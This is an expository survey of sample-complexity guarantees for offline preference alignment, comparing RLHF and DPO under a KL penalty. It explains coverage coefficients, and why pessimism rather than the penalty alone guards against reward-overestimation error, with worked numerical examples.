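# Sample-complexity guarantees for offline preference alignment with a reference-model penalty, and the role of pessimism

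## Learning a policy from fixed preference data

Offline preference alignment improves a language model using a fixed dataset of human judgements, in which people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. A training procedure uses these judgements to fit an estimate of response quality, called the reward. It then trains the model to increase this estimated reward, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model before alignment. Nobody adds judgements during training, so the procedure cannot get feedback on responses that are not in the dataset.

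Learning from a fixed preference dataset raises the question of how many judgements are enough, and the harder question of what happens to the responses that nobody judged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments in which a language model writes), there are about 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) tests its alignment method on a dialogue dataset of 170,000 judged pairs, and no budget would be large enough to have every possible response judged. A guarantee therefore has to rely on assumptions about how the quality of unjudged responses relates to that of judged ones, and on some control over how far the new model strays from the judged ones.

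### The data

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the description of the data that most of the theory shares. A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each response to a prompt, so a language model is a policy. The reference model is the policy π_ref. A prompt x comes from a fixed distribution, π_ref produces two independent responses to it, a and b, and a person labels one as better. Repeating this n times gives the dataset.

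Real preference datasets fit this description loosely. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the summarisation judgements were about outputs from a model that was trained similarly to the reference model but was not the same one. The dialogue judgements were about outputs from an unknown model, so Rafailov and colleagues had to fine-tune a stand-in reference model on the preferred responses.

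The theory also treats a whole response as one action, which earns one reward and ends the episode. This set-up is called a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses it too. It suits the data, since people judge complete responses, but it leaves out that a language model generates its response token by token, which matters for the comparison of training methods below.

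Some theorems assume that the data contain noisy rewards instead of comparisons. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) first analyses a setting where each data point is a prompt, a single response, and that response's true reward plus random noise. This makes the proofs simpler, and the paper then extends the results to comparisons.

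For comparisons, something has to connect the label to the reward, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, it assumes

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be preferred. The better response has a 73% chance of being preferred when the reward gap is 1, and a 95% chance when the gap is 3. At a gap of 1, more than a quarter of the labels therefore favor the worse response, even if every judge follows the model perfectly. These errors average out only through repeated comparisons or structure shared between responses.

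Comparisons don't reveal the overall level of the reward, since adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves each preference probability unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is harmless here, because two rewards that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt have the same optimal policy under the penalty. A more serious concern is that the model uses a single reward to explain everyone's labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) concede in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that this is unreasonable for labels pooled across many raters, but they still use the model for most of the paper, which is fairly typical of the field.

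### Two objectives and the penalised optimum

There are two ways to score a policy. The plain objective is its expected true reward,

J(π) = average of r(x, a), with x from the prompt distribution and a from π.

The penalised objective subtracts a charge for moving away from the reference model:

J_β(π) = J(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Here KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The person training the model chooses the penalty weight β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

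There are two reasons to penalise departures from the reference model. First, Xiong and colleagues point out that a policy maximising reward alone typically gives a single response to each prompt, without the variety expected of a language model. Their example is a policy that maximises a safety reward, which tends to refuse every request. Second, the fitted reward is trustworthy only near the data, and the penalty is meant to keep the policy there. Huang and colleagues dispute how well it does this.

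The penalised objective has a maximiser that fits on one line, and a good deal of the theory hangs on it. Fix a prompt. The objective is then

Σ π(a) [ r(a) − β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) ].

Since r(a) equals β log exp(r(a)/β), both terms go into one logarithm:

−β Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / (π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β)) ].

This is nearly a KL divergence. The trouble is that the denominators do not sum to 1. Let Z be their sum, Z = Σ π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β), and divide through by it, which defines a proper policy:

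π_β(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

The objective becomes

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not involve π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only at π = π_β, so π_β is the unique optimum. It is obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

The same line also shows that any policy's shortfall from the optimum on the penalised objective equals β KL(π‖π_β), averaged over prompts. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the corresponding identity for multi-step problems. Learning a policy to accuracy ε on this objective is therefore the same as learning the distribution π_β to KL accuracy ε/β.

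If a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under π_ref and with rewards 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the optimal policy multiplies the better response's odds by e ≈ 2.72, giving it a probability of 73%. This equals its Bradley–Terry win rate, so the policy gives each response as often as judges would pick it. At β = 0.1 the multiplier is e^10, about 22,000, and the better response's probability exceeds 99.9%.

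If the reference model instead gives the better response only 20% of the time, then at β = 1 the odds of the better response rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, and the optimal policy still gives the worse response 60% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state the general condition in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*: the optimum favours the better response a over b only if log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)) exceeds −(r(a) − r(b))/β. In the example this requires β below about 0.72. More data cannot correct the preference for the worse response at β = 1, because a learner that finds π_β exactly has already optimised the penalised objective.

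### Two routes to a policy

The true reward r is unknown, and there are two standard ways around this. The older one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works in two stages. The first stage fits a reward by maximum likelihood. From some class of candidate rewards, usually the functions that a given neural network can represent, it picks the r̂ under which the observed labels were most probable:

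r̂ = the candidate maximising Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The second stage looks for the policy that maximises the penalised objective with r̂ in place of r. It generally uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses from the current policy, scores them with r̂ and adjusts the policy. Swamy and colleagues call this stage online because the policy keeps producing new responses. The whole procedure is still offline in the sense used here, because no person judges the new responses.

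Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward. It runs the closed form backwards. Take logarithms of the formula for π_β and solve for the reward:

r(a) = β log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) + β log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Bradley–Terry involves only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

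P(a beats b) = σ( β log(π_β(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π_β(b)/π_ref(b)) ).

The policy is now the only unknown in the formula for a label's probability. DPO finds the policy that maximises the likelihood of the observed labels, which makes training an ordinary classification problem. In the two-response example at β = 0.1, the policy with odds of e^10 has an implied reward gap of 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is the gap the judges' labels came from.

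The two methods end at the same policy when the candidate rewards and candidate policies match. This means that each reward in the class equals β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π in the policy class, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, and that each policy in the class corresponds to a reward in the same way. Both methods then search the same set of label probabilities, indexed by rewards in one and by policies in the other, so they find the same best fit to the labels. Swamy and colleagues prove this for a penalty weight of 1, assuming exact optimisation and a policy class that contains the DPO optimum over all policies. They need no assumption about how many judgements there are or which responses the data cover. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) contains the same correspondence for a general penalty weight, provided both methods use the same one.

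Yang and colleagues argue for a further restriction, because they think the two routes diverge whenever the reference model is skewed enough that π_β gives the worse response higher probability. This seems inconsistent with the derivation, since the substitution is an identity that holds whichever response is more probable under π_β. Given many Bradley–Terry labels on the skewed pair above, the DPO likelihood peaks at odds of 0.68, the same odds that reward fitting leads to. Their condition does identify a real defect, but it is in the target that both methods share.

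The assumption that the reward and policy classes match fails in practice. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) analyse the consequences with unlimited data in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. If the reward class contains the true reward but the policy class is too small to contain π_β, the two-stage route does at least as well as DPO on the penalised objective, and sometimes strictly better. If instead the reward class is too small to contain the true reward, DPO has the advantage.

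With limited data, DPO can do worse than reward fitting even when the reward class and the policy class both contain the truth. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses whose reward depends on k features out of d. A reward-fitting method that exploits this sparsity has a squared error of order k log(d)/n, while for DPO no estimator can do better than order d/n once n is large. For k = 10 and d = 1,000, these are roughly 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants. The difference arises because the policy generates responses token by token. The probability of the first token has to account for everything that might follow it, so a simple reward can require a complicated policy. A theorem about reward fitting therefore carries over to DPO only where the classes match.

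### Reading a sample-complexity guarantee

Most results in this field have the same form: with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy's suboptimality is at most ε, provided that the dataset size n is at least some threshold, called the sample complexity. Suboptimality is the shortfall from a comparison policy, which may be the optimum or any other policy. The probability is over the draw of the dataset, since an unlucky draw can mislead any method. Greater certainty usually requires relatively few extra samples, because δ tends to enter through log(1/δ), which only rises from 3.0 to 7.6 as the failure probability drops from 5% to 0.05%.

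An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of data points that suffices for a particular algorithm on every problem that meets the assumptions. A lower bound means that, for any algorithm, there is some problem on which it needs at least that many data points. Easier problems can need fewer, so Zhao and colleagues note that their algorithm may beat their own lower bound on such problems without contradiction. When the two bounds match, the worst-case sample complexity is known up to constants.

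The notation omits those constants. O(1/ε²) means at most some fixed multiple of 1/ε² once ε is small, Ω(1/ε²) means at least some fixed multiple, and Θ(1/ε²) means both. A tilde, as in Õ, means that logarithmic factors are also omitted.

The remaining factors usually include the size of the reward class and a coverage coefficient. The size enters as log N for N candidate rewards, or roughly d for rewards linear in d features. The coverage coefficient measures how much more often a policy produces a response than π_ref does. Many of the upper bounds also require pessimism, which means the algorithm chooses a policy using a deliberately low estimate of reward.

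The discarded constants can be large. The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues uses an explicit margin of error for the fitted reward. With 100 candidate rewards, a 1% failure probability and 10,000 data points, that margin is about 0.2 on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and it is then multiplied by a coverage factor that is larger for rarer responses. Bounds like these show how the amount of data needed grows, but they are a poor guide to how many labels to order.

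Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.01 requires 10,000 samples at a rate of 1/ε² and 100 at a rate of 1/ε. Halving ε quadruples the first number and doubles the second. The 1/ε² rate is the same as for simple averaging. The mean of n noisy observations has an error of about 1/√n, so reducing the error to ε takes about 1/ε² observations. No method can improve on this rate in general for the objective without the penalty. A rate of 1/ε is possible with the penalty because the loss can then grow with the square of the reward error.

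The faster rate also depends on β, however. The lower bound of Zhao and colleagues is proportional to 1/(ε·max{ε, β}), and Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, finds the same denominator in problems with many steps. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this expression equals 1,000, whereas 1/ε is only 100. When ε is larger than β, the expression becomes 1/ε², which is the slower rate.

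It is tempting to put a 1/ε theorem beside a 1/ε² theorem and conclude that the first method needs less data. If the theorems concern different objectives, the comparison means very little, because ε measures different things. The two-response example, with equal reference probabilities, shows how different:

| Penalty weight β | Better response under π_β | Shortfall of π_β on the plain objective | Shortfall of π_ref on the penalised objective |
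|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 0.475 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.269 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 | 0.431 |

The plain shortfall is measured against a policy that always gives the better response. At β = 10, the untouched reference model is within 0.02 of the penalised optimum, so a learner aiming for ε = 0.02 can return that model without using any data, even though it gives the worse response half the time. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise warns that the learning problem in its own theorems can become trivial when the penalty is strong enough.

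A guarantee on the penalised objective can be converted into one on the unpenalised objective, but this requires more samples. Suppose a policy is within ε of the penalised optimum. Its unpenalised shortfall from any comparison policy π is then at most ε + β KL(π‖π_ref), since π cannot exceed the optimum on the penalised objective and the learned policy's own penalty is never negative. Reducing the second term to ε requires β = ε/KL(π‖π_ref). Ignoring coverage, a sample requirement of order 1/(βε) then becomes KL(π‖π_ref)/ε², which is the slow rate again.

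## How accurate the fitted reward is, and for which policies

Guarantees on either objective start from a bound on how far the fitted reward r̂ is from the true reward r. Maximum likelihood gives such a bound for the responses that π_ref produces. The learned policy produces other responses, and extending the bound to them accounts for much of the data required.

### What comparisons identify

Since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes neither the label probabilities nor the optimal policy, a sensible measure of error should ignore such shifts and look at the error in a difference:

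e(a, b) = [r̂(a) − r̂(b)] − [r(a) − r(b)].

The shift can vary from prompt to prompt, so we can't learn from comparisons whether one prompt earns more reward than another. We don't need that information to choose a policy, because the policy doesn't affect which prompts it receives.

Comparison data can also fail to identify parts of the reward that matter. Suppose the reward is linear, r(a) = θ·φ(a), where φ(a) is a list of d features of the response and θ holds their unknown weights. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) analyses maximum likelihood in this setting, where the likelihood depends on the features only through φ(a) − φ(b). If a feature has the same value for both responses in every pair, it cancels, and its weight can't be estimated from the data. This is harmless for a feature of the prompt, such as its difficulty.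 But if π_ref always answers in English, we also can't estimate how much the judges value English, which matters once a policy starts answering in French.

### The maximum-likelihood bound

Suppose there are N candidate rewards and one of them equals the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, an assumption called realisability. The bound then follows from a short argument about how likely a wrong candidate is to fit the data better than the true reward.

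Each candidate predicts a probability p̂ for each of the two possible labels, whose true probability is p. Its squared Hellinger distance from the truth, H², is the sum of (√p̂ − √p)² over the two labels, averaged over prompts and over pairs from π_ref. For a single data point, the average of √(p̂/p) at the observed label is 1 − H²/2. Because the data points are independent, the product of these square roots over all n data points has average (1 − H²/2)^n, which is at most exp(−nH²/2).

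Maximum likelihood picks a wrong candidate only if that candidate explains the labels at least as well as the truth does, which means that the product is at least 1. A non-negative quantity with average m reaches 1 with probability at most m. So each candidate at distance H² or more has a chance of at most exp(−nH²/2), and the chances for all N candidates add up to at most N exp(−nH²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

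H² ≤ 2 log(N/δ)/n.

Huang and colleagues start from the same standard inequality. The logarithm appears because a wrong candidate's chance of being selected falls exponentially with n. Squaring the number of candidates therefore at most doubles the data needed.

The bound so far concerns label probabilities, and the slope of the logistic function turns it into one about rewards. The slope at z is σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at zero and falls off on both sides. If rewards lie between 0 and R, differences lie between −R and R, so an error of e in a difference moves the predicted probability by at least σ′(R)|e|. The squared error in probability is at most the squared Hellinger distance. Write s² for the average of e² over pairs from π_ref. Then

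s² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / (σ′(R)² n).

With R = 1, 100 candidates, a 1% failure probability and 10,000 comparisons, this gives s² ≤ 0.048, or a typical error of about 0.22 in a reward difference.

Published versions have the same log(N/δ)/n but very different constants. Huang and colleagues prove a bound of 128R²e^(4R) log(N/δ)/n, which is 6.4 in this example. With rewards between 0 and 1, the squared error of a reward difference cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative at that sample size. The constant is large partly because they use the rewards implied by policies, which can fall outside the true range, and so they clip differences at 2R. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) has a lemma with a much smaller constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, the squared errors summed over the pairs in the dataset are at most 2e log(N/δ), which is about 50 here, or 0.005 per pair. The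 lemma covers only the pairs already in the data, and extending it to new pairs adds a term of order log(N/δ)/n.

The argument requires realisability, meaning that the true reward is among the candidates, because it rules out a wrong candidate by comparing its fit with that of the true reward. If the true reward is missing, maximum likelihood converges to the closest wrong candidate as the data grow, and s² stops shrinking at some positive value. For DPO-style methods, the policy class must contain the optimal policy for the chosen penalty.

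Linear rewards and neural networks give infinitely many candidates, so N is usually replaced by the covering number. This is the smallest number of functions in the class needed so that every function in the class is within a small tolerance of one of them on every prompt and response. For linear rewards with d features and weight vectors of length at most B, Zhao and colleagues quote a covering number of order (1 + B/tolerance)^d, whose logarithm is roughly d log(1 + B/tolerance). With 1,000 features, B = 1 and a tolerance of 0.001, the logarithm is about 6,900, compared with 4.6 for a class of 100 candidates.

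The least structured reward class is a table with a separate reward for each pairing of S prompts with A responses. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, put the logarithm of its covering number at about S·A. A table of all 100-token strings would therefore need more than 10^470 labels, so a useful guarantee for a language model needs a class in which labels on some responses help estimate the rewards of others.

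### The cost of a wide reward range

The slope σ′(R) is about e^(−R) when R is large, so the bound above grows like e^(2R). This growth reflects a real property of comparisons, since labels carry less information about the exact reward gap when the gap is large. When two responses differ by 5 in reward, the worse one wins about once in 149 comparisons, and when they differ by 6, about once in 404. Telling these two cases apart takes hundreds of labels, nearly all of them identical. Telling a gap of 0 from a gap of 1 is much easier, because the better response's win rate moves from 50% to 73%. A label at a gap of 5 carries about 38 times less information about the exact gap than a label at a gap of 0.

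Rescaling the reward to run from 0 to 1 does not make the exponential factors smaller, because in the Bradley–Terry model a reward gap of 1 always means a 73% win rate. R therefore measures how consistently the judges prefer the best response to the worst. If they prefer it 99.3% of the time, R is about 5, e^(2R) is about 22,000, and the e^(4R) of Huang and colleagues is nearly 500 million.

Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model and say that all earlier work has it. Some exponential dependence does seem intrinsic, but not any particular exponent, since the proof above divides by the smallest slope twice and the lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* divides by it only once. These proofs also treat every pair as being as uninformative as the most lopsided one. If π_ref mostly produces responses of similar quality, most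 labels are much more informative than that.

### Carrying the error to another policy

Now take a policy π that differs from π_ref. To find its average error, draw a from π and b from π_ref. Averaging over a from π is the same as averaging over a from π_ref with each response weighted by π(a)/π_ref(a):

average of |e(a, b)| under π = average of (π(a)/π_ref(a)) · |e(a, b)| under π_ref.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average square of the error is s². The average square of the weight is

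Σ π_ref(a) (π(a)/π_ref(a))² = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π_ref(a) = C^π.

So C^π is the average under π of the ratio π/π_ref, also averaged over prompts, and the inequality becomes

average of |e(a, b)| under π ≤ √(C^π · s²).

When π equals π_ref, C^π is 1. (C^π − 1 is proportional to the chi-squared divergence between the two policies, which some algorithms use as the penalty.)

Suppose s² = 0.0001, so that a reward difference is typically off by 0.01 on the reference model's own responses. For a policy with C^π = 4, the average error is at most √0.0004 = 0.02. For a policy with C^π = 10,000, the bound is √1 = 1, the full width of a 0-to-1 reward scale.

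The second figure reflects errors that can actually occur, not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose a policy π always gives a response that π_ref gives once in 10,000 times, so that C^π = 10,000, and suppose r̂ is wrong by 0.7 on that response and exactly right on all the others. About one in 5,000 pairs from π_ref contains the response, so a dataset of 10,000 pairs would include it about twice, and s² is about 0.49/5,000, or 0.0001. The reward model looks excellent on held-out data from π_ref, but its average error under π is 0.7.

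The inequality also implies that the sample complexity grows linearly with the coverage coefficient C^π. Getting the error under π down to ε requires s² ≤ ε²/C^π, and s² shrinks like log(N/δ)/n, so n must be of order C^π log(N/δ)/ε², times the factor for the reward range. If C^π rises from 4 to 10,000, the same accuracy requires 2,500 times as many comparisons.

### Other measures of coverage

Zhao and colleagues, and later Ji and colleagues, use C for the largest ratio, max π(a)/π_ref(a) over all prompts and responses, rather than the average one. The largest ratio is at least as large as the average and can be far larger, because one badly covered response to one prompt is enough to raise it. But it gives a stronger guarantee, because multiplied by s² it bounds the average *squared* error under π, whereas the average ratio bounds only the square of the average error. This is useful for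 the penalised objective, where the loss can grow with the squared error.

Both ratios look only at the two policies and ignore the reward class, so they treat each response as if it could be learned about only from its own labels. For linear rewards there is a finer measure. Let φ̄(a) be the features of a minus their average under π_ref for the same prompt, and let Σ be the average of φ̄φ̄ᵀ under π_ref, which is the feature covariance. If the fitted weights are off by a vector v, another use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

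(v·φ̄(a))² ≤ (vᵀΣv) · (φ̄(a)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ̄(a)).

The left side is the square of the difference between the error on a and the average error for that prompt. The first factor on the right is the variance of the error across the reference model's responses, which equals s²/2. The second factor is the feature-covariance measure of coverage. It is large when a has a combination of features that hardly varies in the data, even if many responses in the data resemble a in other ways.

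Zhao and colleagues extend the idea to any reward class with a measure called D². For data consisting of noisy rewards, it is the largest value, over pairs of candidate rewards g and h, of

D²(x, a) = (g(x, a) − h(x, a))² / average of (g − h)² under π_ref.

D² is large when two candidate reward functions can nearly match on the data but still differ on the response a. Its average over one policy's responses gives a single-policy measure, and its largest value over all prompts and responses gives an all-policy measure. For linear rewards, D² reduces to the feature-covariance measure under mild conditions.

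For comparisons, the numerator must also subtract an unknown constant for each prompt, and the denominator becomes the variance of g − h among responses to the same prompt. The constant must be the same for every response to a prompt, and the average of g − h under π_ref works. The paper's printed definition allows a different constant for each response, which is almost certainly unintended because it would always make the numerator zero.

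Two candidate reward tables can differ at only one entry. With noisy-reward data, D²(x, a) is then 1 divided by the probability that a data point lands on that entry, which is the probability of the prompt times π_ref(a). Averaging D² over prompts and responses drawn from π cancels the prompt's probability and leaves the sum of π(a)/π_ref(a) over all S·A entries. Each ratio is at most C, so the average D² is at most S·A·C. With 100 prompts, 10 responses each and C = 4, this bound is 4,000.

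Ji and colleagues point out that the size of the table enters a general theorem's bound twice. On the penalised objective, the sample complexity contains the product of D² and the logarithm of the covering number, which in the worst case are about S·A·C and S·A respectively. They analyse the table directly and show that S·A·C is enough, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In the example, the general theorem would require about 1,000 times as much data as necessary.

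### When the ratios are accurate and when they are too harsh

Ratios are reasonably informative when the reward class contains functions that are wrong about one response and right about the rest, as in the example above where one response has an error of 0.7. Zhao and colleagues also construct a linear problem in which each response has its own feature, so data on one response give no information about another. In that problem, D² is of order d times the largest ratio.

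When responses share features, the error bound can be much smaller than the bound from the ratio. Suppose that a response can be correct, clearly written, both or neither, and that the reward is a weight for correctness plus a weight for clarity. The reference model gives "neither", "correct only" and "clear only" equally often, and gives "both" once in 10,000 times. A policy that always gives "both" has a ratio of 10,000. But the learner can estimate the reward for "both" with almost no examples of it. Comparing "correct only" with "neither" gives the weight for correctness, comparing "clear only" with "neither" gives the weight for clarity, and the reward for "both" is their sum. The feature-covariance measure for "both" is about 8. With s² = 0.0001, the error on it is at most √(8 × 0.00005) = 0.02, whereas the bound from the ratio is 1.

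This adapts an example from Zhao and colleagues, which has no "neither" response. Their version works because its data are noisy rewards, which reveal each weight separately. Comparisons would need a baseline such as "neither" as well as shared features, because comparing "correct only" with "clear only" reveals only the difference between the two weights, while the advantage of "both" over either one is the full weight of the feature that response lacks.

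The measures also rank policies differently. The table adds a more cautious policy, which gives "both" 1% of the time and otherwise samples from π_ref. The D² values are for comparison data and are averaged under each policy.

| Coverage measure | Always "both" | "Both" 1% of the time, otherwise π_ref |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 10,000 | 2 |
| Largest ratio | 10,000 | 101 |
| D², two shared features | 8 | 2.1 |
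| D², separate reward for each response | 9,999 | 103 |

The cautious policy is well covered when measured by the average ratio, because a large error on 1% of its responses adds little to its average error. The largest ratio and the last row are much higher because squaring gives rare large errors more weight.

A low D² can be trusted only if the reward class contains the true reward. If judges give a bonus for being correct and clear together, the additive class does not contain the true reward. D² for "both" would still be 8, and only comparisons that include "both" could reveal the mistake. The ratios need no assumption about how rewards generalise, although the bound on s² still needs realisability. For neural networks, Zhao and colleagues say that heuristics can approximate D² efficiently, but a heuristic value lacks the guarantee. Huang and colleagues, whose theorems use the average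 ratio, note that some other work obtains tighter measures by exploiting the structure of the class, but that their own techniques seem unable to do this.

### Error on the comparison policy and on the learned policy

The remaining step is to turn errors in the reward into suboptimality. Let π be the comparison policy, π̂ the learned policy, and Ĵ(π) the expected *fitted* reward of π. Adding and subtracting the fitted values gives, on the plain objective,

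J(π) − J(π̂) = [J(π) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

If the learner chose π̂ to maximise the fitted reward, the middle bracket cannot be positive. The first bracket is how much r̂ underrates the comparison policy, and the last is how much it overrates the learned one. A constant shift in r̂ cancels between them, so both can be measured relative to π_ref and the inequality from Cauchy–Schwarz applies to each:

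J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √(C^π · s²) + √(C^π̂ · s²).

The same bound holds on the penalised objective for a plug-in method, which maximises the fitted reward minus the penalty. The penalty is known exactly, so it cancels in the first and last brackets.

The second term can be much larger than the first. We can choose a comparison policy that the data cover well, say with C^π = 4, but the optimisation determines the learned policy, and nothing so far keeps C^π̂ small. With s² = 0.0001, the first term is 0.02, but the second is 1 if C^π̂ = 10,000.

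Maximising r̂ also makes a bad outcome likely, because some responses have a high r̂ only through fitting error. Suppose that a common response has a true reward of 0.6, which the data determine exactly. There are also 100 rare responses, each with a true reward of 0.4 and an independent, normally distributed fitting error with standard deviation 0.2. Although the errors average zero, the largest of the 100 is typically about 0.5, which gives one rare response a fitted reward of about 0.9. A learner that maximises r̂ picks that response and gets 0.4, which is 0.2 less than it would get by always giving the common one. The learner would make this mistake about 16% of the time if there were only one rare response, and is almost certain to make it when there are 100.

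The learner could end up at any policy in its class, so its guarantee has to use the largest C^π in the class instead of C^π̂. This is all-policy coverage, and it can be an unrealistic requirement. With 10^470 possible responses, at least one has a reference probability of 10^(−470) or less, and a policy that always gives that response has C^π of at least 10^470. Restricting the class to policies of the form π_ref · exp(r/β)/Z helps, because with rewards between 0 and R the ratio of policy to reference probability cannot exceed exp(R/β), but this bound is still about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

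Huang and colleagues say the two-term bound is tight for non-pessimistic methods such as DPO. They credit *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* with showing that the performance of DPO and of standard two-stage training depends on all-policy coverage when policies have a linear form. More data reduces the second term, since s² falls with n, but the amount needed depends on the worst-covered policy the learner might choose, even when a good, well-covered policy is available.

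A guarantee under single-policy coverage would keep only the first term. The learned policy would then be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well, including π_ref itself, for which C^π = 1. To obtain this guarantee, the algorithm must not favor a policy because its reward is overestimated. If r̂ never exceeds r, apart from a constant for each prompt, the last bracket adds nothing to the shortfall and C^π̂ disappears from the bound. Lower confidence bounds, which subtract an allowance for uncertainty from the fitted reward, are the most direct way to achieve this.

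## Why a KL penalty alone does not stop extrapolation error

The KL penalty does not necessarily keep C^π̂ small, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of π/π_ref, while C^π averages the ratio itself. If a policy always gives one response, making that response a hundred times less likely under π_ref raises the policy's KL divergence by only 4.6 but makes its coverage coefficient a hundred times larger.

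Each policy in the table below gives one particular response half the time and otherwise samples from the rest in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref. The last column is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the average reward error under the policy when s² = 0.0001.

| Probability of the response under π_ref | KL divergence | Penalty at β = 0.1 | C^π (average ratio) | Bound on the average error |
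|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 25 | 0.05 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 2,500 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.2 | 0.62 | 250,000 | 5 |

From the first row to the last, the penalty rises by less than 0.5, while the error bound grows from 0.05 to at least 1, the largest error possible when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee good coverage, although a large one guarantees poor coverage because C^π is always at least exp(KL). *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) calculates that the ratio π(a)/π_ref(a) for a response a can be as large as exp(KL/π(a)). A policy with a KL divergence of only 0.1 can therefore give some response 1% of the time, 22,000 times as often as π_ref does. This does little harm while the response's probability is 1%, but optimisation raises the probability of responses whose fitted reward is too high.

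### How far the penalised optimum can move

A plug-in method returns the policy π̂ = π_ref · exp(r̂/β)/Z. Suppose π_ref gives a common response with probability q₀ and a rare one with probability q, and the fitted reward of the rare one is higher by Δ. The learned policy then prefers the rare response once

Δ > β log(q₀/q).

The right-hand side measures how strongly the KL penalty discourages rare responses, and it grows only as log(1/q). If each response has its own separate reward, the statistical error grows faster, like 1/√q, until the response is so rare that the data contain no examples of it.

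If fitted rewards lie between 0 and R, then Z lies between 1 and exp(R/β), which gives the ratio bound

exp(−R/β) ≤ π̂(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(R/β).

The upper limit is nearly reached when one extremely rare response has a fitted reward of R and all other responses have 0. The same limit applies to C^π̂. For R = 1, the limit falls from about 22,000 at β = 0.1 to 7.4 at β = 0.5.

Smaller values of β matter because the penalty can reduce performance on the plain objective by up to β KL(π‖π_ref). To bring that reduction down to the usual statistical error of about 1/√n, β has to shrink at the same rate. With 10,000 comparisons, β is about 0.01 and the ratio bound is exp(100), or roughly 10^43. Huang and colleagues add that leaving extreme policies out of the policy class can't avoid this, because the class must contain the penalised optimum, whose ratio can be about that large.

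The bound also requires the fitted reward to be bounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but not exponentially rare. Some policies then reach arbitrarily high fitted reward with no more true utility than the base model. For example, suppose that the fitted reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² under π_ref. A policy that puts 0.1% of its probability on responses with fitted reward above a million has a KL divergence of about 0.02 and an expected fitted reward of at least 1,000. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were consistent with light tails, for which the paper proves a favourable result, but it warns that future reward sources may be heavy-tailed.

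### Four responses and a hundred comparisons

Huang and colleagues give a small example with one prompt, four responses, bounded rewards and two candidate reward functions. The reference policy π_ref depends on the number of comparisons n, and the table gives the case n = 100.

| Response | π_ref | True reward | Fitted reward | Learned policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
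| Good but rare | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Bad and rare | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 60% |
| Filler | 49% | 0 | 0 | 0.3% |

The two candidates differ only in which rare response gets the reward of 1. A hundred comparisons contain 200 responses, so the chance that neither rare response appears is 0.99^200, or about 13%. When neither appears, the candidates fit the data equally well, and the example assumes that the learner picks the wrong one. This assumption is reasonable because the two possible truths are symmetric, so any fixed rule for breaking ties picks wrongly for one of them.

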